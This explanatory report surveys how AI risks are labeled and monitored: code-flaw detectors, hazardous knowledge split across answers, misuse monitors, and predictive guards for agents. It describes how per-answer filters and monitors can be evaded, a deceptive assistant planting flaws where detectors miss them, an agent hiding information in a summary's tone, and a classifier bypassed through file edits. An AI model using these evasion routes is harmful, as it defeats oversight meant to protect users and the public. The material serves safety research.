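Familiarity with the test material affects many benchmarks of flaw detection. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that a model may have seen the test cases in training or may recognize clues in their construction. It cites research in which detectors were on average 10.5 percent more accurate on synthetic test sets than on real code. Recall can also fall sharply if a developer can tolerate few false alarms. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports an evaluation by Fei and colleagues in which models missed over 75 percent of real JavaScript flaws under a strict limit on false alarms.

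Newly discovered flaws avoid the familiarity problem, since no model can have read about them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes such discoveries by a model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. They gave the model a program and its source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and reported what it found. Another copy of the model then judged whether each report was real and interesting.

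One discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of it. OpenBSD checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start, which was normally harmless. Other code would crash if the start of a range was both below one position and above a later one, which seems impossible. But OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting them as 32-bit numbers, which gives the wrong sign when the numbers are about two billion apart. A start value that far from the real data met both conditions, so an attacker could crash the machine remotely. A reviewer could have noticed either mistake and dismissed it.

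Even the label for a flaw can depend on later events, as a bug in the video software FFmpeg shows. The mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganized the code. A careful labeler in 2003 could have found a bug, but nothing that an attacker could use. After 2010, an attacker could trigger the flaw with a single video frame divided into 65,536 slices. Ordinary frames have only a handful, which helps explain why years of fuzzing missed it.

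The evidence for the model's precision is fairly good. Human experts checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. But Anthropic hired the experts and was describing its own product. At the time of the report, developers had yet to fix over 99 percent of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the examples in the announcement "hair-raising anecdotes". Most of the published flaws also involve memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm automatically, while no such tool exists for guessable reset codes.

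None of this measures recall, the share of a project's flaws that a model finds, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) therefore tests for known flaws on a controlled benchmark and counts only warnings and false alarms on real projects.

Evidence that systems can find unknown flaws also comes from outside Anthropic. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted the winning system from DARPA's competition to run outside it and found 10 more previously unknown flaws in 8 open-source projects. The adaptation was necessary because all seven teams' systems depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists.

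### Ten thousand pieces of code

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 pieces of code and 1 percent of them contain a serious flaw. A detector with 90 percent recall that also flags 5 percent of sound code will flag 90 of the 100 flawed pieces and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. About 15 percent of those 585 flags are correct, and the detector misses 10 flawed pieces. An unflagged piece has about a 0.1 percent chance of being flawed, compared with 1 percent for any piece before detection.

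Passing the flagged pieces to a second detector with the same rates would leave about 106 flags, 81 of them correct, and raise the number of missed flaws to 19. These figures assume the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models with similar training.

Flagging only code that fuzzing can crash would remove most false alarms. But it would find only 54 of the 100 flaws at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured (34 in 63). Human reviewers might prefer 54 reliable reports to 585 mostly wrong ones, though a developer who needs the flags only for training might not.

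These numbers hold only if the flaws are of the kind used to measure the detector's recall. A deceptive assistant could choose flaws that the detector misses, much as the xz attacker used files that reviewers rarely examined.

### Proof

For the most important properties, developers can sometimes replace testing with mathematical proof. They write the specification in a formal language, and a person or a program constructs a proof that every possible run of the code meets it, including a run on the video frame with 65,536 slices. A simple checking program verifies each step of the proof, so its author doesn't need to be trustworthy.

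A proof covers only the properties in the specification. If the specification requires only that each reset code expire after fifteen minutes and work for one account, a developer can prove that the utility's login system meets it even though the intruder can guess the codes. A better specification would limit the chance that someone who knows the time, but not the server's secrets, can guess a code in ten attempts. Somebody has to think of this requirement before anyone can prove that the code meets it. If the assistant writes both the code and the specification, a person still has to check the specification for omissions.

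Proofs also rest on assumptions about the surrounding software. Suppose someone had proved before 2024 that OpenSSH's source code checks every login key correctly. The proof would still have been correct after the xz backdoor, but it would no longer have applied to the running program. As the server started, the backdoor replaced the address of a function used in checking keys with the address of its own code.

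### Assessing exposure

A flaw can be present for years without anyone being able to exploit it, so *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) distinguishes how long a flaw exists in the code from how long attackers can exploit it. Exposure starts when developers release the code and ends for each user when that user installs the fix.

The most thorough measurements are of how long flaws stay in the code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) collected 5,914 publicly recorded flaws from 11 open-source projects and estimated from each project's revision history when developers had introduced them. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days, so an outcome label after one year would come too early for most of them. Project averages ranged from 758 days for Chromium, the basis of Google's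 browser, to 3,169 for the network tool Tcpdump, with the encryption library OpenSSL at 2,602.

An exponential distribution fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days. In the three projects the researchers tested separately, the type of flaw made no significant difference to lifetimes. They also expected modern fuzzers, which spread around 2016, to shorten the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux, but saw no noticeable effect.

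Other estimates vary with the method. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives 218 weeks, also about four years, but notes that this is probably an overestimate. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a 2017 study by Li and Paxson that found a median of 438 days, which Alexopoulos and colleagues regard as a lower bound. All these figures leave out undiscovered flaws, so the true lifetimes could be longer.

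Exposure also depends on who finds the flaw first. Suppose defenders searching alone would need four years on average, and attackers sixteen. If both search at a steady rate, the attackers have a 20 percent chance of finding it first. If new tools made the attackers ten times faster but didn't help the defenders, that chance would rise to 71 percent, even though the code hadn't changed.

Changes of this size are realistic, at least in the ability to exploit known flaws. Carlini and colleagues had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to build working attacks from Firefox flaws that it had found and Mozilla had since fixed. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A risk label based on what attackers could do a few months earlier would have been far too low.

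The developer of an assistant often doesn't know where customers will run the code the assistant writes. The cautious choice is to label every serious flaw as catastrophic, regardless of its exposure, since writing fewer flaws doesn't make an assistant less useful.

Honest mistakes could hide a deceptive assistant's few deliberate flaws, but considering how much damage each flaw could do could help distinguish them. If the code is equally difficult, accidental flaws should be about as common in newsletter software as in pump controls. A deceptive assistant, however, would have reason to put its flaws where they could do the most damage, such as in pump controls.

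## Labeling hazardous knowledge that arrives in pieces

Unlike the flaw in the login system, the answers about bacteria, drying powders and ventilation are dangerous only when one person has all three. A labeler who scores each answer separately and adds up the scores can misjudge the danger of the set, counting a dangerous fact twice if two answers contain it, or missing the danger completely if each answer is useless without the other.

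### A secret split in two

Suppose a secret, S, is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone flips a fair coin and records the result as A, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. They then compute B, the exclusive-or of A and S, which is 0 if A and S are the same and 1 if they differ. This gives four equally likely cases:

| A | B | S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
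| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who learns that A is 0 can rule out the bottom two rows, but S is 0 in one of the remaining rows and 1 in the other. Learning that A is 1, or learning only B, leaves the same even odds. Someone who knows both A and B can work out S, because S is their exclusive-or.

In information theory, the information that X gives about S is

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about S beforehand and H(S | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning X. Even odds between two possibilities count as one bit of uncertainty, and certainty counts as zero. A alone therefore gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits about S, and so does B alone, but the pair gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

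Now suppose S is dangerous to know, and an assistant gives out A in one answer and B in another. On its own, A is a fair coin flip, like one the assistant might provide to decide who starts a board game, so a classifier that sees only A has to give both flips the same label. If the label is "harmful", the classifier also flags the flip for the board game. If it is "harmless", and the classifier treats B the same way, the two answers together reveal S.

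Linking only some of the answers may not help either. Someone could split S into ten bits by flipping nine coins and choosing the tenth bit so that the exclusive-or of all ten is S. Any nine of the ten bits give no information about S.

Real knowledge rarely divides so cleanly. A question about drying powders may be weak evidence of a harmful purpose, and monitors that link several questions depend on such evidence.

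### How much an answer adds

A better label measures how much an answer adds to what the recipient already has. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define this for a question q whose correct answer, a*, would be dangerous to know. Let p(a* | q) be the recipient's confidence in a* beforehand, and p(a* | h, q) their confidence after receiving a set of answers, h, from the model. The "impermissible information leakage" is

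IIL = p(a* | h, q) × log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ].

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The logarithm measures how many times more confident the recipient has become. Multiplying by their final confidence gives little weight to gains that leave them very unlikely to pick the right answer. Going from 10 to 90 percent confidence counts as 2.85 bits, while going from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, also a ninefold increase, counts as only 0.03. An expert who goes from 90 to 95 percent gains 0.07 bits.

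For the split secret, either half alone leaves the recipient at 50 percent, so the leakage is zero. With both halves they reach 100 percent, and the leakage is 1 × log(1/0.5), or one bit. If the labeler scores each answer given the ones before it, the half that arrives last is assigned the whole bit. The same text can therefore be harmless to most recipients but dangerous to one who already has the other half.

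Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on what someone can learn from k questions in separate conversations. If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from each answer below ε, the total is at most kε plus a term for how strongly the answers depend on one another once the secret is known. That term is zero if, for example, the secret determines every answer. In the split-bit case, kε is zero, so a safeguard that checked only single answers would approve both halves. But anyone who knows S and A can work out B, so the extra term is one bit.

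To compute the leakage for a real person, a labeler would have to know:

- which dangerous question the person wants to answer, and which answers to it are correct
- how confident the person already was in those answers
- what else the person has learned, from the model or anywhere else
- how well the person can put the pieces together.

An AI provider usually has only the text of the conversations and some account details. Most people who ask about drying powders have no dangerous question in mind. A complete list of dangerous answers would itself be dangerous.

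Glukhov and colleagues found that a weaker language model could learn hazardous facts from a stronger one even when a filter checked each question and answer. They could calculate how much information leaked in these experiments because the recipient was a language model, whose confidence they could read directly, and it was answering multiple-choice questions.

A labeler who doesn't know what the recipient already knows can assume the worst. A formal safety guarantee can do this by limiting how much an output reveals to every recipient in a chosen set. But if the set includes every possible recipient, it includes people who lack only the answer in question. Any random bit reveals a secret to someone who holds the matching half, so the labeler would have to flag all random bits, even the result of a coin flip.

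Strict limits on leaked information also make a system less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that randomly replaces some answers with blanks. If the worst answer would leak one bit and the limit is 0.01 bits, the safeguard can return a real answer only 1 percent of the time. If 100 questions share that limit, the figure falls to 0.01 percent. The researchers also prove that any safeguard meeting such a limit restricts what honest users can learn, especially when their questions are close to the dangerous ones.

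A more practical approach is to replace the individual's prior knowledge with a common baseline. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) define uplift as the share of harmful tasks that someone completes with help from a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone. They argue that most existing safety tests cannot measure uplift because they are so easy that an internet search or an unguarded model is enough to pass them. Of 4,800 candidate questions, they kept only 50 in biology, which weak models usually got wrong, guarded models refused, and several strong unguarded models answered the same way.

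The baseline rises as freely available models improve, so a given answer provides less uplift, even though the knowledge in it is just as dangerous.

### Classification by compilation

Governments have long had to decide whether to release individually harmless facts that could be revealing together. A military base's bread order, a fuel delivery and a notice cancelling leave might each be public, but together they could show when a unit will move.

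In the United States, section 1.7 of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. Under this rule, officials could classify the two halves of the split secret together while leaving each half unclassified.

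Under the usual standards, an official can classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, officials must leave it unclassified, which is the opposite of ARC's rule that a classifier should flag what it does not understand. Each classification needs a date or event that ends it, usually within 25 years. People authorized to hold the information can challenge its classification before an impartial reviewer.

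The argument behind classification by compilation is called the mosaic theory. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, examines how US agencies used it to refuse public requests for records, especially after September 11, 2001. He accepts that the theory is essentially valid, but argues that agencies applied it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse. He wants courts to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also finds the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but notes that people usually invoke it as an argument.

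A mosaic claim can be impossible to disprove. An official can say that the bread order might complete a picture for some enemy who has the other pieces, and the person requesting it cannot show that no such enemy exists. Assuming the worst about every recipient creates the same problem. Requiring officials to describe the damage helps, but outsiders may be unable to check the description, because the executive order lets agencies leave out of a marking any details that would reveal more secrets.

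AI providers could borrow the requirement to be specific. A label on a set of answers would then have to list the answers and describe what someone could do with all of them together but not with any one alone. A reviewer could dispute such a label more easily than a bare suspicion score.

### Labels on conversations, accounts and topics

A provider can label whole conversations, accounts, groups of accounts or topics instead of single answers. A wider label covers more of the pieces together, but it also covers more innocent activity that a classifier could mistake for harmful activity.

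*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that judges each response in the context of the whole conversation. A lightweight first stage screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more capable classifier. The system refused 0.05 percent of production traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate was probably lower. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. These results are strong evidence that the system resists requests for forbidden answers, but they don't show how often it would notice individually harmless answers that add up to hazardous knowledge across separate conversations.

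In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps, typically seven. The relevant part of the benchmark has 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations, in which a language model wrote the assistant's side and simulated its tools. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10 percent of the harmless conversations.

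**Accounts.** Labeling an account lets a provider consider questions asked weeks apart, but the person asking about powders used more than one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model examines them together. The researchers tested the monitor on simulated traffic, with cybersecurity tasks divided among accounts and mixed with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

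| What the monitor examines | Harmful cases caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant's latest message | 78% | up to 10% | Pramod and colleagues |
| Whole conversation | 96% | up to 10% | Pramod and colleagues |
| One conversation at a time (10 times as much harmless traffic) | 75% | 2.7% | Brown and colleagues |
| Many accounts (10 times) | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% | Brown and colleagues |
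| One conversation at a time (100 times) | 55% | 1.5% | Brown and colleagues |
| Many accounts (100 times) | 66% | 1.5% | Brown and colleagues |

More context helped in both studies. Their figures are not directly comparable, because Brown and colleagues counted a whole campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. The 78 percent in the first row also shows that the pieces in the benchmark were much less innocuous than the halves of the split secret, which a monitor reading one message could classify no better than chance.

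False alarms are also a serious problem. In the simulated traffic, which had 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent would mean wrongly refusing about 400 conversations, more than the number of harmful ones. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

They also checked when each monitor first raised an alarm. The best monitor did so between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the job in only 50 percent of harmful conversations. The monitor with 96 percent recall did so in 17 percent. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparation. For a risk label, an early alarm could be a correct prediction, but one of the 21 early alarms the researchers inspected came before anything harmful had appeared. The labels for the first harmful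 step are also uncertain. Language models assigned them, and a second rating of 40 conversations picked the same message only 67.5 percent of the time.

When an assistant refuses a request, it matters whether a label applies to the request or to the assistant's output. Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues used as monitors flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations in which the assistant refused the first harmful step, even though they were supposed to judge the assistant's actions. The assistant's output was harmless, so a catastrophe classifier should not count it against the assistant. The request could still be useful evidence about the user's account.

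A provider can also restrict a whole topic, whoever asks about it. This avoids linking accounts, but it treats everyone as a possible attacker. Food and medicine manufacturers routinely dry powders, so restricting that topic would make an assistant much less useful to them. A topic label makes more sense when few people have a legitimate reason to ask and the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. Similarly, the US order prohibits classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

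A provider that linked all its accounts perfectly would still miss what a person learns from a textbook, a colleague or another company's model. These outside sources can make an answer matter less, because the person could have found the same fact anyway, or more, because the person already knows the rest. The provider usually cannot tell from its records which is true. Brown and colleagues found that grouping similar requests works only when the pieces leave enough related evidence. Questions about bacteria, powders and ventilation, for example, may look like ordinary questions from three different fields.

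### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Knowing the answer to a question is different from being able to use it. A randomized trial can measure what people manage to do with a model's help. Random assignment also makes the groups similar on average, so researchers don't need to find out what each person knew beforehand.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet. A randomly chosen group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

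The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

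This null result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with the models and 12 percent without them, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. They greatly overestimated the success rates in both groups. With so few successes, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent.

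Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

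The trial measured the average effect of everything the models said over eight weeks, so its result cannot be used to label any one answer. It also gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. On the other hand, the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They suggest that experts may benefit more than novices because experts can recognize a model's mistakes. We can learn little from a trial of novices about the few people who already have most of the necessary skills and might need only one more answer.

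## Labeling agent actions with delayed effects

An AI agent's actions can combine to cause harm, as separate answers can, but the actions are easier to examine together because whoever runs the agent usually has a log of everything it did. However, the log can't include events that haven't happened yet. When the hospital group's agent deletes the old backups, the log shows a routine deletion that nobody has reason to question.

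*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two ordinary actions together cause harm. An agent sets up a computer to calculate the lighting for a video game. The lighting software needs a component called OptiX 6, which works with version R580 of the graphics driver. Later, the agent plans to install version R590 on the same computer to train a machine-learning model. In the example, OptiX 6 doesn't work with the new driver, so the update would break the lighting software. The same update would be harmless on a computer without that software.

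The driver case is hypothetical, and broken game lighting is not catastrophic. But computers that control pumps or store patient records also have hidden dependencies, and an agent can break one with an equally ordinary update.

### Judging the past and forecasting the future

A guard is a program, usually a language model, that checks an agent's actions while the agent works and can stop the agent. A reactive guard judges what the agent has done so far and, in some designs, the action it proposes next. A predictive guard also forecasts what will follow and uses the forecast in its judgment.

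In the driver case, a reactive guard might allow the update because it is official and fits the user's request. A predictive guard would first generate a written prediction of the effects, such as that the update will disable OptiX 6 and the next lighting job will fail. It could then block the update.

Reactive and predictive guards differ less than it may seem, because calling an action dangerous is already a forecast. A reactive guard that knew about OptiX 6 might also object to the update. A predictive guard makes the forecast in a separate step, so developers can train that step, and people can read the forecast and check whether it came true.

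Several groups built predictive guards in 2026. One of these guards, *SafePred* (2026), checks agents that operate a computer. *DreamGuard* (2026) distinguishes immediately hazardous actions from actions that look harmless but contribute to a hazard many steps later. It can pass an action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or the risk has built up gradually.

### How JANUS makes its labels

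Xiong and colleagues needed many examples of agents heading toward harm, and collecting them from real systems would have been slow and dangerous. They simulated them instead, in five steps:

1. Language models write a scenario, consisting of a user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a rule for judging the result. Some scenarios also include malicious instructions hidden in a file or an email.
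2. One model plays the agent, and another invents what each tool returns. No real tool runs, so nothing real can break.
3. A reviewing model checks that the simulated run makes sense, is complete and contains the intended risk. If it fails, the system tries again, up to a limit.
4. The researchers cut each run at important decision points. Everything before the cut is the prefix, and everything after it is the continuation.
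5. GPT-5.5 labels the prefix and writes a summary of how the continuation unfolded.

A prefix gets the label "safe" if the task can go ahead without harm, "unsafe" if the prefix contains enough evidence that the run will lead to harm, and "potentially unsafe" if there is a real risk but no explicit harmful intent. The procedure produced 75,180 examples, of which 34,100 were safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe.

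These definitions describe a risk label, since they depend on the evidence in the prefix. But the guard's instructions define "unsafe" to mean that the continuation will contain harmful actions, which is closer to an outcome label. The two labels differ when harm follows a prefix that looks innocent. The driver update could be such a case if nothing in the prefix mentioned the lighting software.

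Each prefix also comes with only one continuation. If a deletion has a 2 percent chance of ending in disaster, one simulated run will almost certainly end well. Estimating that chance would require restarting the simulation from the same point hundreds of times, and the result would still be the rate of disasters in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in the real world.

### Learning to forecast and judge

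The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to do both jobs and called the resulting guard VANGUARD. For each prefix, it writes eight forecasts of the continuation, and then makes eight judgments based on each forecast. A judgment earns up to 0.9 for the right label and 0.1 for the right format. The reward for a forecast is

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × usefulness,

where similarity measures how well the forecast matches GPT-5.5's summary of the continuation, and usefulness is the average reward of the eight judgments based on it.

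Suppose a forecast has a similarity of 0.6 and leads to six correct judgments out of eight, all in the right format. If a wrong label earns nothing, the forecast's usefulness is 0.1 + 0.9 × 6/8 = 0.775, and its reward is about 0.69. Training then makes the model more likely to write forecasts that score above the average of their group of eight.

Rewarding only similarity to the continuation is not enough, because a forecast can match it closely and still omit the one event that causes the harm. Rewarding only usefulness would let a forecast score well by hinting at the right label without predicting anything. The instructions forbid the forecast from giving a verdict, but hints can be subtle. In the loan experiment in *MONA*, for example, an agent passed information to another model through the tone of a summary.

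Once trained, VANGUARD writes one forecast before each of the agent's actions and then gives a label. It blocks the action only if the label is "unsafe".

### How much forecasting helped

Xiong and colleagues tested VANGUARD on four collections of agent tasks designed by other researchers. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of test cases that end in the harm being tested for. It also covers cases without an attacker, in which the agent plans badly.

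The average rate was 0.071 with VANGUARD, compared with 0.230 across six other defenses and 0.397 with no guard. The six ranged from weak to strong, and one made almost no difference on two of the four collections. The best, with an average of 0.160, was plain Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers started from, so their training cut the rate by a little more than half. VANGUARD's largest advantage was on LPS-Bench, which tests planning over long tasks. There it reduced the rate from 0.842 to 0.075, while the best other defense reduced it to 0.323.

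The researchers compared several versions of the guard on three of the collections to find out how much of this came from forecasting. They also measured how many of the 97 harmless tasks in one collection the agent completed.

| Version of the guard | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full version | 0.072 | 68% |
| Trained without forecasting | 0.149 | 53% |
| Trained to forecast, but judging without a forecast | 0.123 | 56% |
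| Given a summary of the true continuation | 0.052 | 68% |

The versions without forecasts let through more harm and stopped more harmless work. A guard that was only less strict would have let through more of both, so forecasting seems to have made the judgments more accurate. The agent completed 68 percent of the harmless tasks with no guard, so the full version did not lower the completion rate. But 97 tasks are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms.

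The last row of the table suggests that better forecasts would help only a little more in these tests. Even with a summary of what was really going to happen, the guard failed to prevent harm in about 5 percent of cases. Those failures must have causes other than a wrong forecast, such as a summary that omitted the important detail or a guard that misjudged a correct summary.

Most of VANGUARD's success also depended on seeing nearly all of the run. Its average rate was 0.280 when it saw only the first quarter, 0.175 at half and 0.121 at three-quarters. On LPS-Bench, its rate after a quarter of the run was 0.498, worse than one of the ordinary guards at 0.332. So VANGUARD is good at stopping harm that is a few steps away, but much worse at recognizing it from an early step. In a separate test, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026)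 also found that models' safety forecasts became less reliable further ahead.

### What a simulated run can teach

A guard trained on simulated runs can learn only the consequences that the simulator includes. The driver case would be useful in training only if the model generating the tools' replies had learned that R590 disables OptiX 6. Otherwise, the simulated installation would succeed, the lighting job would run normally, and GPT-5.5 would probably label the update "safe". The labeler might lack the same fact, since language models are trained on much the same text.

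Another problem is that simulated runs can end before the harm occurs. A run about a hospital group's storage bill would probably end once the agent had cut the bill. It would not include the attack five months later, because nothing in the task calls for one, so the deletion would look harmless even if the guard had learned to forecast well.

The labels also can't be used to estimate how common harm is. The researchers kept only runs that showed the risk they wanted, and more than half of the examples are unsafe or potentially unsafe. This selection is sensible for training, but harm is much rarer among real agents, so the guard's precision would be lower in use.

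VANGUARD did well on tests designed by other researchers, which partly addresses these worries because its own simulator had not produced the tasks. But some of those tests also rely on a model to decide whether the agent behaved safely. Xiong and colleagues trained each version of the guard only once, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller differences.

Two design choices would also matter in practice. In training, the researchers cut the record of past actions to 6,000 characters, roughly a thousand words. An agent that installed the lighting software last month would have done a great deal since, so the record might no longer include the installation. The label "potentially unsafe" also never stops an action, although it is the natural label for one with a small chance of a terrible result. Holding such actions for a person to review, as *DreamGuard*'s middle option would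 allow, seems a better way to handle possible catastrophes.

### When the harm is something left undone

An agent can cause harm by failing to act, even when every action it takes is acceptable. Suppose a hospital's agent has permission to decrypt a file of patient records to repair it. It decrypts and repairs the file, reports success and leaves the decrypted copy where other users can read it. Once the agent decrypted the file, it had a duty to delete that copy, and it didn't.

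Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such duties obligations. They first looked at code that agents had written for an existing set of programming tasks, counting only runs in which the code worked. For agents using the model GLM-5.3, 57 percent of those runs were unsafe because of an unfulfilled obligation and 30 percent because of a forbidden action, with some runs having both. An agent using another model added a "remember me" option to a login page but never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old session could stay usable long after it should have ended.

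To test whether guards notice such omissions, the researchers ran agents on real programming and system-administration tasks and collected 5,684 usable records. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out likely cases and listed the unfulfilled obligations in each. Two experienced software engineers then corrected the lists independently. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on the complete list in 82 percent of cases, and they discarded cases that remained ambiguous. The final test has 240 records, half with at least one unfulfilled obligation and half with none. The 120 records with omissions contain 339 obligations in total.

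Of 14 existing models, the best found 49 percent of the obligations. No model listed exactly the right obligations in more than 10 percent of the cases that had any. Models sold or published as guards did much worse than general-purpose ones, finding at most 6 percent of the obligations, and one never reported any. They had learned to look for forbidden actions, which these records might not contain.

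Feng and colleagues then trained their own guard on 40,000 artificial examples. A model first chose which obligations the agent would neglect, then wrote a record in which the agent neglected exactly those. These choices served as the labels, which are usually added after a record is written. The resulting guard found 58 percent of the obligations and listed them exactly in 22 percent of cases. A guard trained on the same number of examples written without such a plan found 45 percent and listed them exactly in 8 percent of cases.

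Delay made the task harder even within a single record. Five of the existing models averaged 43 percent recall when at most four actions followed the earliest obligation, but 25 percent when more than sixteen did. These obligations were already in the record, so a guard could find them without predicting anything. A guard that loses track of a decrypted file after sixteen actions is unlikely to connect a driver update with lighting software from the month before.

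The researchers also tested whether the warnings helped. When a coding agent first tried to finish each of 186 tasks, it received a warning from their guard about what it still had to do. The number of solutions that both worked and passed the safety tests rose from 12 to 28. Another 22 worked but were still unsafe.

Like the code flaws, an unfulfilled obligation is a surrogate for harm, because the engineers judged what the agent should have done, not whether harm followed. False alarms could be a problem. The trained guard flagged 86 percent of the records with obligations and 11 percent of those without. At those rates, if 5 percent of an agent's runs left something important undone, about 71 percent of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

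With an omission, it is also unclear which action to label. Decrypting the file was acceptable, and no later action was wrong. The natural choice is to label the agent's attempt to finish, because the agent should have deleted the file by then. This works less well for duties that fall due after the task ends. If an agent installs a security certificate that expires in a year, somebody has to renew it long after the agent has finished, and a check at the end of the task can only show whether the agent arranged for the renewal.

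### Rules that need no long forecast

A labeler can catch many delayed harms without predicting them by checking whether an action made later harm more likely or harder to repair. Four such checks compare the system's state before and after the action.

An **irreversibility** rule flags an action if nobody can undo it with what remains afterwards. It flags the deletion of the hospitals' only backups on the day it happens, whether or not an attack ever comes. The check has to use the current state of the system. If a file has two copies, deleting either one is reversible but deleting both is not, and two agents could each delete a copy while relying on the other copy. The rule misses the driver update because anyone can reinstall the old driver, though perhaps not before the lighting work misses its deadline. It also raises false alarms on emails and payments, which nobody can reverse without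 the recipient's help.

**Permissions gained.** An agent that makes itself an administrator to move one file can then do far more than its task requires. A program can detect this by comparing the agent's permissions before and after each action. But an agent can do a lot of damage with permissions it already has, and the hospital group's agent presumably had permission to delete backups. The comparison also misses an agent that reads someone else's password in a file, because its listed permissions stay the same.

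Processes left running are also easy to list. In one of the artificial cases that Feng and colleagues wrote, an agent turns on a debugging tool to examine a billing program. If the agent leaves it on, another user of the machine can later run commands inside that program and read private records. Comparing the running programs at the start and end of the task would reveal that the tool was still on, and a similar comparison of files would reveal the decrypted patient records. Neither comparison would reveal the missing check for expired sessions, because the agent left nothing behind. The labeler also has to know what the user wanted, since a login server that the agent was asked to install is supposed to keep running.

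The remaining check is whether an action affects other people's systems. Those people haven't agreed to the risk, and the agent usually knows little about what depends on their systems. This check misses harm to the user's own computers, including the harm from the driver update and the deleted backups. It also requires an accurate list of who owns which systems.

Anthropic already uses rules of this kind in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks the agent's actions and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The alternative was to ask the user for permission each time, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully.

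The rules are hard to apply to unclear cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on ambiguous requests in which the classifier missed most of the actions it should have blocked, partly because the agent could make risky changes through file edits, which the classifier did not check. A check that covers only certain kinds of action will miss the same change made another way, so comparing the system before and after the action is safer than judging the command alone.

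### A package that ran on 15 outside systems

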